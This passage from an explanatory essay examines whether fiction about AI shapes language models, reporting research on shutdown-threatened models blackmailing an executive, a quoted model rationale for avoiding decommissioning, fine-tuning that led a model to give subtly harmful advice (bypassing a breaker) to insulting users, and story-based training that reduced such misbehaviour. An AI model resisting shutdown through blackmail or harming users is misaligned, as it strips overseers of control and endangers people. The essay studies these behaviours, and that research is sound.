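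The experiment's new documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news reports and lectures, so it didn't test fiction alone. The researchers also tried fiction by itself, adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped far less than documents about specific dangerous choices. Most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and a kindly AI in a story may teach a model little about what to do when somebody tries to shut it down.

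The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and were already far behind the best systems when the work appeared. Each result comes from a single training run because training was too expensive to repeat. The tests also had models choose between two written options for what an AI would do, and a model's choices may differ from its actions when it has real tools.

The amount of text matters too. One percent of the main training text was 5 billion tokens, or about 50,000 novels. Even if stories about abandoned weapons and discussions of them amounted to as much text as 500 novels, they would make up 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the amount in the experiment.

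### Good stories as a treatment for blackmail

The most direct claim about science fiction comes from Anthropic. In 2025, its researchers tested AI models in a fictional scenario where an AI that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair.

One model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". The robots in "Prototype" kill their makers for much the same reason. So the model might have copied a fictional AI, or it might have worked out for itself that it couldn't pursue its goal after being switched off.

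In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of Claude's training had rewarded such behaviour, but decided that the main problem was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while in the test Claude was acting on its own with tools. It fell back on what it had learned earlier, and they think it "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction.

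Claude behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This is some evidence that the model was working out how a particular character would act, and that its safety training had mostly taught it about a character called Claude. The name would make no difference if the model were only calculating how to reach its goal. Claude still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, though, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

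The researchers then tried to change the model's expectations with better stories. They had an AI write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, about 140 novels' worth, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. A larger collection that also included documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

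In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good mental health, for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the earlier documents alone, so a rate of 30 percent would fall to between 10 and 23 percent. They don't know whether the psychological lessons mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

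The stories may work because a narrator can explain why a character does something. In a separate experiment without fiction, the researchers trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave, and the model's rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

These results show that good stories can help, but they don't prove that bad stories caused the bad behavior, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A direct test would be to train two large models on data that differed only in whether it included science fiction, then run both through the office scenario. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered model, but their filter also removed factual writing about AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by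 reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stated as fact in its headline what the researchers had called "most likely".

The researchers ran most of these experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they warn that other companies may get different results. They found that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from several attempts by other teams to shape models by training them on documents between pretraining and post-training. The effects tended to disappear in one attempt when developers trained the model to reason, and were weaker in another when the model had to resist active pressure.

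### Which characters does a model copy?

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with stories that contain no AIs. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9 percent of the conversations with insults. The test conversations covered subjects that weren't in the stories. In one, a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. When the user insulted the model, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

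The model could even pick up a preference that no character had expressed in words. In another set of stories, the adviser helps well with spreadsheets, but the narrator describes body language that hints the adviser dislikes them. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, chose spreadsheet work over comforting someone 43 percent of the time after reading neutral stories, but only 16 percent of the time after reading these.

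The researchers also tested which characters influenced the model most. They gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The model took up the habit of the helpful characters, who more closely resembled the assistant it was already trained to be, in about half of its test conversations. It took up the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth.

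If this holds for machines in fiction, the most frightening ones may have the least influence on an ordinary assistant. A berserker has little in common with a polite program that helps people with their tax returns. The dutiful Bolo on New Devon and the courteous robot in "Prototype" have much more in common with it. A developer who filtered out only the obvious villains would leave both of them in. However, a habit of talking about bees is very different from a disposition to ignore a recall order, and nobody has tested whether fictional machines have this effect.

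The amount of exposure was also artificial. The researchers gave a finished model thousands of similar stories at once, whereas a model is normally trained on a Bolo story once among billions of other pages. The influence also depends on the role the model is playing. When the researchers instructed the same models to be dismissive, the models switched to the dismissive characters' habit, so they had learned both habits, and which one they showed depended on the instructions. A model asked to play the computer of a lost warship might therefore still draw on the berserkers.
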